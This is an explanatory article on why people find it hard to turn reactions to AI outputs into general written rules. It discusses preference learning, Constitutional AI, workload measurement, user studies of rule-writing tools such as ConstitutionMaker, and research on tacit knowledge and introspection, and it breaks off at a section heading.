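# Why People Find It Hard to Turn Feedback on AI Outputs into General Rules

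## From a reaction to a rule: the task and how its effort is measured

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text in reply to instructions in ordinary language. Its users constantly judge whether its answers suit them, usually quickly. To get later answers right, they usually have to write an instruction, but many people who can spot a bad answer at a glance struggle to write the instruction that would have prevented it. Three terms distinguish the parts of this task. A *reaction* is the immediate liking or disliking of an output, before the person has given any reason. A *rationale* is a stated reason why that one output is good or bad. A *principle*, or rule, is a written instruction meant to govern many later outputs.

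An invented case shows how the three can differ. Maya runs a small team, and she asks an AI assistant to draft an email to her colleague Tom about moving Thursday's meeting. The draft begins "I am writing to enquire whether it might be possible", and she immediately says it is "too stiff". She opens the settings page for instructions that apply to every conversation and types "be informal". She likes the next few emails. Then the father of another colleague, Priya, dies, and Maya asks for a condolence letter. The assistant follows her rule and opens the letter with "Hey Priya, so sorry about your dad!"

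Maya took four steps between the draft and the rule: she noticed a fault, gave a rationale, chose the rule's scope and worded it for the model. The fault was easy to notice because the draft was plainly wrong for Tom, though she might have missed one in a merely passable draft. Her rationale, "too stiff", was vague. It could refer to the opening phrase, the length, the hedged verbs or a lack of warmth, and she may have named whatever came to mind. She hardly chose the scope at all, and by leaving out any condition she applied the rule to every email she would ever send. The wording was a separate problem, because by "informal" Maya meant short sentences and no preamble, but the model produced "Hey" and an exclamation mark. Limiting the rule to close colleagues would not have fixed the letter, because Priya is one.

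Some researchers divide the work less finely. In *ConstitutionMaker*, Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) report that people writing rules for chatbots found it "a difficult two-step process" to state their feedback and then convert it into a principle. The second step involves deciding both the principle's scope and its wording, which are worth separating because a person can get one right and the other wrong.

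People do this work in several places, and a bad rule reaches further in some than in others. A prompt, the instruction typed for one task, has the smallest reach. In the chatbots that Petridis and colleagues considered, a correction made in one conversation did not carry over to the next, so users had to repeat it. Standing instructions, such as Maya's settings or a project document that a coding assistant reads at every step, do carry over. A rubric, a written list of criteria for judging outputs, goes to graders, who may be people or other models. Developers also write principles for use in training. In a prompt, "be informal" can spoil one email. In a rubric, it would lead graders to mark down every appropriately sober condolence letter, and in training it could shift the model's manner for everyone who uses it. The *specification* is all the written instructions for a task, wherever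 they appear.

### Two ways of telling a model what people want

One way to use people's reactions avoids rules almost entirely. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get a high score, and somebody has to supply the formula for that score, called the reward function. Nobody knows quite how to write one for scrambling an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for tasks where people "can only recognize the desired behavior", not necessarily demonstrate it. The researchers showed a person two clips of a simulated robot or a game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network then learned to assign rewards that fitted the answers. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total rewards it assigns to clips A and B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is $e^{R_A}/(e^{R_A}+e^{R_B})$,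 so totals of 2 and 1 give A a 73% chance. Meanwhile, the robot trained to collect as much of this predicted reward as it could, and new comparisons kept correcting the network. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which the team saw no clear way to write a reward function by hand. Team members made those comparisons themselves, so the result is weak evidence about untrained judges. The researchers also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

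The other approach brings back written rules. Developers were already training language models on human comparisons, typically tens of thousands of them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, objected that nobody could read so many labels and summarise their combined effect. They replaced the human labels for harmfulness with about ten written principles. In the first stage of training, a model answered a provocative request, criticised its answer using a principle drawn at random, and rewrote it. The team repeated this process, then trained the model on the final rewrites. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the better one according to a principle, and these choices replaced human comparisons of harmfulness in the reinforcement learning. The team still used human judgements of helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred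 the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human harm labels. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way" for research purposes.

The two methods divide the labour of Maya's four steps differently. A person comparing clips only has to notice which is better, and the network has to infer how far that judgement extends. The network can still get the scope wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the predictor captured only part of what people wanted. On the game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless volleys. This is roughly the problem with the condolence letter, except that here nobody had written a rule. The method also relied partly on words. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task before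 comparing clips, and on one robot task an instruction to prefer upright postures helped human feedback beat simulated feedback based on the true score.

With written principles, people take all four steps themselves. *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's account of the principles behind an early version of its Claude models, describes developers doing this much as Maya did. They found that the trained model could be judgemental or annoying, so they added principles asking for answers that were not preachy or condescending. Anthropic calls this kind of adjustment relatively easy, which seems to conflict with the idea that writing rules is hard. But its developers arrived at many of their principles by trial and error and could retrain the model and check again, whereas Maya found out what her rule did from a letter to a bereaved colleague. The developers also observed that one broad principle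 worked remarkably well, while much longer and more specific ones tended to generalise worse. Anthropic gives no figures for this, and it concerns models of that period, but it counts against the assumption that adding detail will fix a bad rule.

### Measuring the effort

To say that writing a rule is harder than reacting, researchers need a measure of difficulty. The usual one is a questionnaire from aviation, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, defined workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance, so it depends on the person as well as the task. The index has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and the person's own view of how well they did. Mental demand matters most for rule-writing. Its wording in NASA's manual is "How much mental and perceptual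 activity was required", with thinking, deciding and remembering among the examples, followed by a question about whether the task was easy or demanding, simple or complex, exacting or forgiving. The person marks a line from low to high, and the mark is converted to a number from 0 to 100.

In the original procedure, people also compare all fifteen pairs of scales and say which scale in each pair contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight, and the overall score is the sum of the weighted ratings divided by fifteen. Many researchers now skip the weights and simply add or average the six ratings. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) looked at 29 studies that had compared the two versions. The simpler one was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in others still, "so it seems you can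 take your pick". The index is widely used. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) cite a count of 522 papers that used it between 2006 and 2024 at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, including nearly a tenth of the conference's 2024 papers.

The NASA-TLX may not measure effort reliably. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) had 98 people type sentences with a single key while groups of letters lit up in turn. For one group, the lights moved twice as fast, and these people needed about twice as many steps per character. Yet they rated the task 48 on average, compared with 52 in the easier group, a difference well within chance. Ratings also correlated only weakly with typing performance (−0.23, where −1 would be a perfect match).

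The index tracked task difficulty better in the email-writing part of the experiments by Kuo and colleagues than in the typing part. Fifty-four people drafted emails from information in an attachment, and they rated the workload higher when the attachment held more details to sift, or buried them in unformatted text, than when it was short and clear. The design probably explains much of the contrast, because each email writer did all three versions, while each typist worked at only one speed and had nothing to compare it with. Hart and Staveland had already noticed that people agree fairly well about which tasks are harder, even though they disagree widely about the absolute rating a task deserves. A claim that the same people found one way of writing rules less demanding than another is therefore more informative than a score of 60 on its own.

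Even then, the rating is a report of an experience, and Hart and Staveland point out that no "actual" workload exists to check it against. People forget, and they have little access to the processes behind their own decisions. Matthews (2019) suggests that such ratings may describe how people perceive themselves and relate only loosely to what the brain is doing. Hart wrote that what happened just before can also affect the ratings, and saw no prospect of a useful general threshold above which workload is too high. Babaei and colleagues found papers that reported the mental demand item alone as if it measured workload as a whole, and they advise against this. It is less misleading to report the item as a rating of how much thinking a task required.

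The larger gap is that a self-rating of effort does not measure the quality of the rule. Maya typed two words in a few seconds and would have rated her mental demand close to zero. A more careful user might spend ten minutes on exceptions for bereavement, complaints and strangers, rate the work at 80, and end up with either a much better rule or a convoluted one that fails in other cases. The index does ask people how well they think they did, but Maya would have rated herself well because the condolence letter had not yet come up. Hart found in her review of 550 studies that workload ratings may or may not move together with performance, and considered this a reason to measure both. For rules, measuring performance means testing them on held-out cases, which the writer did not have in mind. Without such a test, a drop in mental demand could mean that a tool took over some tedious work or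 that people stopped thinking about the rule's scope.

Other measures avoid self-report but can also mislead. *Promptile* (2026), a study of a tool for reusing parts of old prompts, recorded completion time, the number of prompts people submitted and features of the final prompt. Such measures are easy to collect and hard to fake, but a short time can mean that the task was easy or that the person gave up, and people can keep their results steady by working harder without the measures showing it. The number of words typed is an even worse guide to thought, because "be informal" is the same length whether it took a second or an hour. Some experimenters add a second task, such as responding to a tone, and treat slow responses as a sign that the main task is using up attention. However, Kuo and colleagues note that the second task can itself add to the load.

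Researchers can use physiological signals to track effort as it happens. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) combined pupil size, heart rate from a sensor on the upper arm, and a nine-point rating of mental effort. But the signals need interpretation, and specialists have not agreed on which are most reliable. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) predicts that one ratio of brain-wave frequencies will be lower when programmers have AI help, but does not predict whether blinking and the skin's electrical activity will be higher or lower. An experimenter also cannot tell from a widening pupil whether Maya is weighing the scope of a rule or looking for a synonym for "stiff".

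Using many measures at once helps less than one might hope. Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Questions the Right Way*, recorded brain activity, NASA-TLX ratings, conversation turns and the completeness of prompts while people worked with and without a system that asks them what they want. With the system, average workload fell from 39.6 to 21.7, and the share of checklist elements that prompts covered rose from 42% to 91%. But only four people took part, and all of them did the task unaided on the first day and repeated it with the system on the second. This order seems more likely to favour the system, since people tend to find a task easier the second time, although Sankar and colleagues argue that it makes the test conservative. The completeness score also records only whether an element is present. Tone is one of the elements, so Maya would get credit for writing "be informal".

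Three explanations for rules like hers recur in the research, and all of them can be true at once. Maya may judge stiffness by tacit knowledge, which she cannot fully put into words. Her criteria may form only as she looks at outputs, which is known as criteria drift, so before the letter to Priya she had no view to write down about whether condolences should be informal. Or she may have known that condolences call for a different tone, but thought one stiff email didn't justify the work of spelling that out for a machine.

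## What happens when people write rules for a chatbot

Maya is invented, but in 2023 Petridis and colleagues at Google Research watched real people do similar work. They observed eight people writing principles for chatbots without help, then built a tool called ConstitutionMaker and compared using it with writing principles by hand. Few studies have looked so directly at how people turn reactions into rules. The language model is old, though. The paper doesn't name it and describes it only as a model that people could prompt in the same way as GPT-3 (2020) or PaLM (2022). A current model might follow some of the rules that this one didn't. People's difficulty explaining why they disliked a reply probably depends less on the model.

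### Eight people, 79 principles

The eight participants were two designers and six software engineers at a large technology company, and all had written prompts before. They spent 25 minutes writing principles for chatbots they chose themselves, such as a chemistry tutor, a travel agent and the manager of a role-playing game. Afterwards they discussed what had been hard.

People had some trouble coming up with feedback at all, because the replies were mostly passable, with no glaring errors, and better ones were hard to imagine. When they did react to something, they often had an intuition that they struggled to turn into a principle. Even someone with a clear complaint, such as that the chatbot hadn't introduced itself, might not know what to write. People found that rules worked better if the rules specified both what should happen and when, for instance that the bot should introduce itself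 at the start of the conversation and say what it can help with. They also wanted to check whether a particular rule was working, but the early version of the tool only let them restart the whole conversation.

Petridis and colleagues collected 79 principles from this workshop and follow-up sessions, and sorted them into two kinds. An *unconditional* principle applies at every turn. It might set a personality ("Act grumpy all the time"), keep the bot to one subject or limit replies to 20 words. A *conditional* principle applies only in certain situations. It can depend on the whole conversation, as in a rule that a travel bot should produce an itinerary once it has all the information it needs. It can also depend on the user's latest message, or on what the bot is about to do, as in a rule to avoid bullet points when making suggestions. Some conditional principles take several turns to carry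 out. For example, the game manager's author wanted the bot to put small obstacles in the player's way and never let a first attempt succeed.

Conditional principles are harder to write because the writer has to think of the condition and describe it so that the model can recognise it. Maya wrote "be informal" without a condition, although she wanted informality only in some situations. The researchers don't report how many principles of each kind they collected, so we can't tell from their collection how often people leave out a condition they would have wanted.

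### How the tool turns a reaction into a rule

A person using ConstitutionMaker names a chatbot, describes its purpose and starts talking to it. At each turn the model produces three candidate replies, each with buttons below it for *kudos*, *critique* and *rewrite*.

Kudos opens a menu of three generated reasons why the reply is good, with a box for typing a different one. Critique offers the same choices for what is wrong with the reply. The model then turns the chosen or typed reason into a principle, using a prompt that includes the conversation so far. The researchers designed this prompt to produce specific, conditional principles. For example, if the complaint is that a music bot did not ask about the user's preferences, the principle might tell the bot to ask which genres or artists the user listens to before recommending anything. With rewrite, the person edits the reply directly.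 The model first describes how the two versions differ, then derives a principle from the difference. The researchers found that describing the difference first made the principles more accurate.

The new principle joins a list in the chatbot's prompt. The person can edit it, or rewind the conversation to see whether the replies change. People can also write principles themselves without using the buttons.

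The tool therefore helps with all four of Maya's steps. Comparing three replies makes a fault or merit easier to notice, the menu offers possible reasons, and the tool suggests a scope and wording when it converts the feedback into a rule. The person still has to react and judge whether the proposed rule is right.

### The comparison with writing by hand

Fourteen professionals at a large technology company, including designers, engineers and data scientists, each used two versions of the tool for 20 minutes. The full version had all the features described above. The baseline let people rewind, but it showed only one reply at a time and had no feedback buttons, so they wrote every principle themselves. Each person worked on a holiday-planning chatbot in one version and a meal-planning chatbot in the other, and the researchers varied the order of the versions and which chatbot went with each.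 They asked people to act as chatbot designers and encouraged them to write at least ten principles for each bot, but only useful ones.

Afterwards, people rated both versions by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| Measure | Full tool | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The rules can effectively guide the bot | 5.79 | 4.0 |
| Converting feedback into rules was easy | 5.86 | 3.93 |
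| Writing rules was quick and efficient | 5.86 | 3.64 |
| Mental demand (lower means less effort) | 3.0 | 5.21 |
| Principles written per chatbot (a count) | 6.78 | 4.42 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The two versions did not differ significantly on another statement, about being able to think of diverse rules. Twelve of the fourteen people preferred the full tool.

The drop in mental demand is informative because the same people rated both versions. But the statement they rated, "I had to work very hard (mentally) to think of and write rules", combines two tasks. Someone who knew exactly what to ask for but struggled with the phrasing could give the same rating as someone who had no idea what to ask for. The baseline score for ease, 3.93, is also less extreme than the contrast between the versions suggests. It is almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, so people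 on average found converting feedback by hand neither easy nor hard.

The higher number of principles is less clearly a benefit. People wrote one about every three minutes with the full tool and one every four and a half minutes with the baseline, and they averaged fewer than ten with either. They also wrote rules for different reasons. When the full tool showed them three replies, they usually picked a favourite and gave it kudos if it had a quality their rules did not yet cover. When the baseline showed them one, they tended to write a rule only if the bot did something wrong. One participant, P8, said that a bot already doing the right thing "doesn't need a rule from me".

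P8 has a point, but a good reply can be a matter of luck. Another participant, P5, told the holiday bot that she was travelling with two young children and later asked for hikes near Denali, in Alaska. Only one of the three replies mentioned that its hikes suited young children, and she gave it kudos. Later, while using the baseline, she said that with only one reply she sometimes didn't know what she was missing. The principle generated from her kudos told the bot to consider information the user had already given, which applies to much more than hikes and children. It is hard to say whether she had wanted something that broad before she saw it.

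### Who supplied the reasons

The fourteen people produced 95 principles with the full tool. Of these, 40 came from kudos, 28 from critiques and 13 from rewrites, and they wrote the other 14 by hand. They found rewriting cumbersome and generally preferred to describe what they liked or disliked.

People picked one of the generated reasons for 37 of the 40 kudos, but typed their own for 20 of the 28 critiques. Altogether, 45 principles, nearly half, began with a reason the model had written.

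These numbers are some evidence against the idea that people know they dislike something but cannot say why. Most of the time, people who critiqued a reply wrote their own reason instead of choosing one of the three on offer. They may have had a particular complaint that the model failed to guess. But the figures leave out anyone who felt vaguely dissatisfied and moved on, and a typed reason can still be a poor one. P4, for example, told the holiday bot about a week-long trip to Japan and immediately got a seven-day itinerary. She criticized the reply for not taking the user's interests into account, which is a fair reason but doesn't specify what the bot should have done. The tool turned her critique into a rule to ask about interests before providing an itinerary whenever the user mentions a location. P4 said the rule expressed what she wanted a little better than she could.

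The kudos are more ambiguous because the data don't show why someone picked one. A person who picks "it explains why each dish is easy to make" may have noticed that about the reply, or may have liked the reply for no particular reason and accepted the suggested one because it sounded plausible.

### Four rules and what went wrong

P9 came closest to reacting without a reason. He asked the meal bot which pizzeria on a list had the best thin crust, and it named one. He disliked the answer, and from the critique menu he chose the complaint that it gave no information about the other places. The tool produced a principle that when a user asks about an attribute of items in a list, the bot should cover every item that has it. The new replies compared the crusts. He said of his first reaction, "I didn't really know how to put it into words yet", and described the suggestion as at least one of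 many potential reasons.

Petridis and colleagues present this as the tool helping people move from intuition to deliberate thought. It may have, but P9's own description doesn't show whether he found the actual reason for his dislike or settled for a reasonable one. He might equally have disliked the bot's certainty, or wanted to know why that crust was the best. Only further cases, such as a reply that named one pizzeria and explained the choice, could show which reason was right.

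P11 had a different problem, which was knowing what they wanted but leaving most of it out of the rule. Using the baseline, P11 wrote "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences", but meant that the bot should ask about preferences and allergies before producing a meal plan. The rule gives a topic and a general attitude, but not what the bot should do or when. Petridis and colleagues report that under-specified rules like this often had no effect on the bot, which frustrated people. They suggest that the baseline encouraged such rules because it felt more like an ordinary conversation, so people slipped into the role of a user and wrote as they would talk. A current model might infer that it should ask about allergies, but that would still be a guess.

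The full tool sometimes produced rules that were too narrow. The holiday bot asked P7 some questions to narrow down the options, though no rule required it. P7 liked that the bot was gathering context and picked a kudos that praised it for asking about budget. The resulting principle was "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options", and from then on the bot asked only about budget, which was worse than what it had done without the rule. The researchers say such cases were rare, but this one shows why the number of rules is a doubtful measure of success.

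P2 wrote two rules that contradicted each other. He asked the holiday bot for dog-friendly hotels, got three, wanted more and wrote "Provide >= 10 recommendations". Later he asked which of several options the bot recommended, and it listed the good points of all of them. He wanted a decision, so he added a rule that a request for a recommendation should get exactly one. The bot then alternated between the two rules. Each rule was a sensible response to the reply that prompted it, but he had not checked either against the situation that led to the other. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a procedure that would force such a check. A model sees both the comparisons that a faulty principle gets wrong and those it gets right, and is told to revise the principle to fix the wrong ones without spoiling the right ones.

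P2's second rule also asks for roughly the opposite of P9's. P9 was unhappy that the bot picked one item and ignored the rest, while P2 was unhappy that it covered everything instead of picking. A bot serving both would need more information than either of them wrote down. *Botender* (Kuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for online communities that share a bot. Its system generates test cases meant to expose gaps in the instructions and disagreements among the people writing them.

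A few participants doubted that sentences were the right way to write rules. P13, who was trying to shorten the bot's replies, thought a slider would work better. P14 had rules for different stages of the conversation and wanted to draw the conversation's branches, because it was hard to see how the rules were related in a flat list.

### Which help mattered

The baseline in this comparison lacked both the alternative replies and the feedback buttons, and the buttons combine suggested reasons with automatic conversion into rules, so the fall in mental demand could come from any of these features. The sample was also small and drawn from one company, all participants had some experience of prompting, and they could tell which version had more features.

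*Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) later adapted the method for 25 people with counselling experience, who created simulated patients for trainee counsellors to practise on. The tool kept kudos, critique and rewrite, but showed only one reply at a time. Louie and colleagues reasoned that counsellors could tell, without seeing alternatives, when a reply did not sound like a real patient. The counsellors also explained their feedback in their own words, and the model turned that feedback into principles.

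The counsellors answered four of the same questions. Mental demand averaged 3.20, close to the 3.0 for ConstitutionMaker, and they rated ease at 6.12 and efficiency at 6.3. The ratings stayed good without three replies to choose from, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from converting feedback into rules automatically. The evidence is only suggestive because no group of counsellors wrote rules by hand and, unlike the Google study's participants, the counsellors knew their subject well. They also used a newer model, GPT-4, and each recreated a difficult case from memory. In pilot sessions, the request to make a patient "realistic" had confused counsellors, since real patients behave in so many ways.

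The counsellors still had to edit 11.4% of the principles by hand. One found it hard to frame feedback "in an overarching way" when it was about a specific part of a reply. Another kept giving the same feedback because the patient's behaviour wasn't changing, and got more principles much like the existing ones.

*PersonaMail* (2026) also suggests that people benefit from having options to choose from when writing emails. Sixteen people rated their cognitive load at 3.91 when they could select from structured options and 5.18 when they prompted Google's Gemini freely, although the structured version took more time at the start.

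### Whether the rules were any good

Petridis and colleagues asked only the people who wrote the rules whether those rules guided the chatbot effectively, and did not test the finished rules on new conversations. People could see some of a rule's effects when they rewound a conversation, but that mostly tests the rule on the case that inspired it. *C3AI* (2025) points out that the researchers also did not train a model on the principles to see how well they steered it. The later *ConstitutionalExperts* (Petridis, Wedin and colleagues, 2024) does measure performance, but its system learns principles from labelled data, so nobody has to put a reaction into words.

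Louie and colleagues had five outside counsellors read transcripts without knowing which patients had principles and which had only a written scenario. The counsellors rated the patients with principles 0.31 points higher for authenticity on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.80 points higher in the creators' own ratings. For readiness for use in training, the gain was 0.39 points in the counsellors' ratings and 0.64 in the creators'. The rules seem to have helped, but less than the creators thought. The counsellors also often disagreed about which patient was better. In one case, a counsellor found the patient with principles formulaic and robotic, while its creator thought it talked like an actual person.

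*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) tested whether a model following people's written instructions agreed with them on new cases, which is the most obvious test missing from the ConstitutionMaker study. Sixteen university students in South Korea wrote instructions for a model that moderates comments, once with a plain prompt editor and once with a tool that generated difficult comments. When a student marked the model's decision as wrong, the tool suggested two possible reasons. The student could pick one or write another, try it on three similar comments, and then accept or edit a proposed change to the instructions. After each session, the students labelled 20 real posts that they had not used while writing, and the researchers checked whether the model, following each student's instructions, agreed with that student's labels.

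Agreement was better with the tool, with an average F1 score of 0.69 against 0.56 without it. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed violations and false alarms lower it. The students wrote about the same number of policy statements either way, but with the tool they more often included concrete examples (9 of 16 students against 2) and explicit exceptions or constraints (13 against 9). Even with a 2025 model, four of the students using the plain editor ended up with instructions that, like P11's rule about dietary preferences, made no difference, leaving the model's decisions on all 20 posts unchanged.

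One student said the reason for marking a decision wrong could be "ambiguous to put into words" and that seeing suggestions helped. But this tool also combines several aids, so the better scores can't be credited to the suggestions alone. The students also labelled the posts after using it, which may have changed their standards as well as their instructions. Lee and Kahng removed some of the aids in a simulation with imaginary moderators who followed fixed rules. One round of revision raised accuracy from 0.40 to 0.50 with stated reasons and similar cases, but only to 0.43 without them. But the imaginary moderators always had a correct reason ready, so the simulation shows that a good reason helps but doesn't include the work of finding one.

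A clear rule can still fail because the model applies it badly. In tests of an early version of Roleplay-doh, 55 of 276 replies from GPT-4 failed to follow the principles or fit the conversation. Some of these errors involved conditional principles. For example, the model sometimes followed a rule to respond hesitantly to encouragement even when nobody had offered any. Louie and colleagues reduced such errors by having the model turn each principle into yes-or-no questions and check which questions applied before revising its reply.

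More recent work shows a similar pattern with coding agents, which write and edit software somewhat independently. In *ZORO* (2026), twelve people used a tool that enforces written rules on such an agent, and carried 56 rules from one task to the next. The agent had applied 43 of them correctly in the first task. People revised the other 13, and 12 of those then worked. Rules for code may be easier to repair than rules for tone, since a person can often see whether the agent ran the tests or named a file correctly. The figures also measure whether the agent obeyed a rule, as P7's bot did perfectly with the budget rule, and not whether the rule was a good one.

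Better models have not removed the difficulty of explaining a fault. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 chatbot users, 11 of them experienced with complex tasks. People described giving vague instructions such as "Improve the flow", and their feedback usually concerned only the latest reply. Several said they could not find the words. One knew what they wanted but did not have "the right adjectives", and another said it is hard to explain why a reply is wrong. People also said they repeated the request "out of sheer laziness" or found it quicker to fix the text themselves. These are recollections from interviews, so they can't show how often people lacked the words and how often they avoided the effort, and the same person sometimes reported both.

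## First explanation: people judge by knowledge they cannot put into words

Some of the chatbot users whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed could not find the words for what was wrong with a reply. According to one long-standing view of judgement, a larger vocabulary might have helped them, but not enough, because people judge partly by tacit knowledge, which they cannot put into words. If so, a better adjective than "informal" would not have solved Maya's problem. She knows a stiff email when she reads one, but has never held that knowledge in words.

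### Knowing more than we can tell

The best-known statement of this view comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands, but usually can't say what they recognise it by. Police got round this by having witnesses assemble a likeness from pictures of noses, mouths and hairlines. Polanyi accepted that the method worked, but the witness still had to match a pictured nose to a remembered one, and could not say how. Users of ConstitutionMaker do similar matching when they choose from its menus of reasons. P9 could see that a suggested complaint was close to his own, although he had not been able to produce it himself.

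Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. To recognise a face, a person relies on its features while attending to the whole. A pianist relies on her fingers while attending to the music, and may stumble if she turns her attention to them. Likewise, a reader relies on an email's greeting, rhythm, punctuation and omissions while noticing that it sounds stiff. When she then names one of these features, she reports only part of what she relied on.

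Rules can still be useful. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi wrote that cyclists stay upright by steering, for a given angle of tilt, into a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and a learner who memorised it would still fall off. Polanyi called the rules of a skilled practice maxims. They guide people who already have some grasp of the practice, but they cannot replace that grasp. For example, "Be informal" is a good maxim for someone who has worked with Maya for years.

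The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), distinguished tacit knowledge that people hold in their bodies from tacit knowledge that a community holds. Balancing on a bicycle takes bodily, or *somatic*, knowledge. Engineers can write down the physics and build a machine that uses it, so the knowledge is tacit only because human riders can't steer by equations. Cycling in traffic also takes *collective* knowledge, such as what drivers in a particular city mean by a glance or a wave. These conventions vary by place and keep changing, and people learn them by living among others who know them. Collins saw no way for a machine to acquire this knowledge without becoming part of a society.

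Email manners are mostly collective knowledge in this sense. Language models complicate Collins's argument because they have learned many conventions from text. If they hadn't, the instruction "be informal" would have had no useful effect. But what counts as stiff in Maya's team is more local, and perhaps nobody has written it down.

In the 1970s, Collins followed British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. No laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built the laser. But some of the missing knowledge was quite ordinary, such as how short a particular wire had to be. Collins calls this *relational* tacit knowledge. People could state it, but they keep it secret, assume that others have it, or haven't noticed that it matters. From the outside, it looks much the same as knowledge that nobody can state.

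### What experts left out

Engineers met the same problem when they tried to put expertise into computers. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s drew conclusions from hundreds of if–then rules. To get the rules, an engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote down the answers, ran the program on some cases and came back with the mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of these systems, called this work the bottleneck in building them. Specialists tended to describe typical cases, skip steps that had become automatic and leave out conditions that held in every case they were thinking of. Correcting a rule to fix one case could also make the program get other cases wrong.

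Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney maintained a system that interpreted thyroid tests. It was right about 96% of the time when it went into use, but correcting most of the remaining errors took years and roughly doubled the number of rules. In *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition* (1990), Compton and Jansen argued that interviewers had misunderstood experts' explanations. When experts explain a conclusion, they justify it rather than describe how they reached it, and the justification depends on the case, the alternatives and who is asking.

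Their answer, *ripple-down rules*, asks the expert only to justify a correction to one case. If Maya used such a system, it would store her rule, "be informal", with the email to Tom that prompted it. When the letter to Priya came out wrong, the system would show her both cases and ask how they differed. She would point to the death, and the system would add an exception to her rule, "if the message mentions a death, be sober". The exception would apply only where "be informal" would otherwise have applied, and the email to Tom would stay as it was. If a message about the death of a laptop battery later came out solemn, she would add an exception to the exception. She would never have to decide the full scope of a rule in advance.

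At St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, pathologists used this method in the 1990s to build a system of about 2,000 rules for interpreting laboratory tests. They did this without an engineer to interview them, and each rule usually took a few minutes. This supports the tacit view, because the experts could not recite their knowledge in an interview, but it also limits that view, because they could put much of it into words when they had two cases to compare. They had an advantage over Maya, since their cases consisted largely of measurements that already had names. Someone comparing two drafts may have no measurement labelled "stiffness" to point to.

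### Reasons that merely sound right

People who judge by knowledge they can't report still usually answer at once when asked for their reasons, instead of saying "I don't know." In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed that people often arrive at these answers by working out a plausible reason for such a reaction, much as an outsider would, rather than by looking inward. They then sincerely give that reason as their own.

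In their most famous example, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly. In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean–moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Most students could still recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

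An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, described in the same article, is closer to judging a piece of writing. Women read a long job application in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant's intelligence, likability, sympathy and flexibility, and said how much each fact had affected their ratings. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the facts' real effects for intelligence, but −0.31 for likability and close to zero for sympathy and flexibility. People who had never read the application guessed how such facts would affect them, and their guesses were about as accurate as the readers' reports for each quality. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on the same common theories of what influences people. A later reanalysis of these data reached the opposite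 conclusion, that the readers did have some access to their own reasons.

If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that someone has found the cause of their reaction. Many people would call any email that begins "I am writing to enquire" too stiff, so that explanation may not identify what caused a particular person's reaction.

The stocking study has many critics, and Nisbett and Wilson anticipated some of their objections. They admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that cues about what the experimenters expected could explain their data. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision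 making*, suggest that shoppers may not have been responding to position. They may have looked from left to right and switched to each new pair that was as good as the last, in which case "because it was on the right" would have been the wrong answer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that people can be ignorant of the causes without being wrong about the process.

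A philosopher's commentary on Newell and Shanks objects that identical stockings offer no good reason for preferring one pair, so any reason a shopper gives has to be wrong. The commentary compares the stocking study to testing colour vision in poor light. This objection matters most for rule-writing because a bad email does have something wrong with it, so a person's reason for rejecting it can be correct.

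### Reasons that change the judgement

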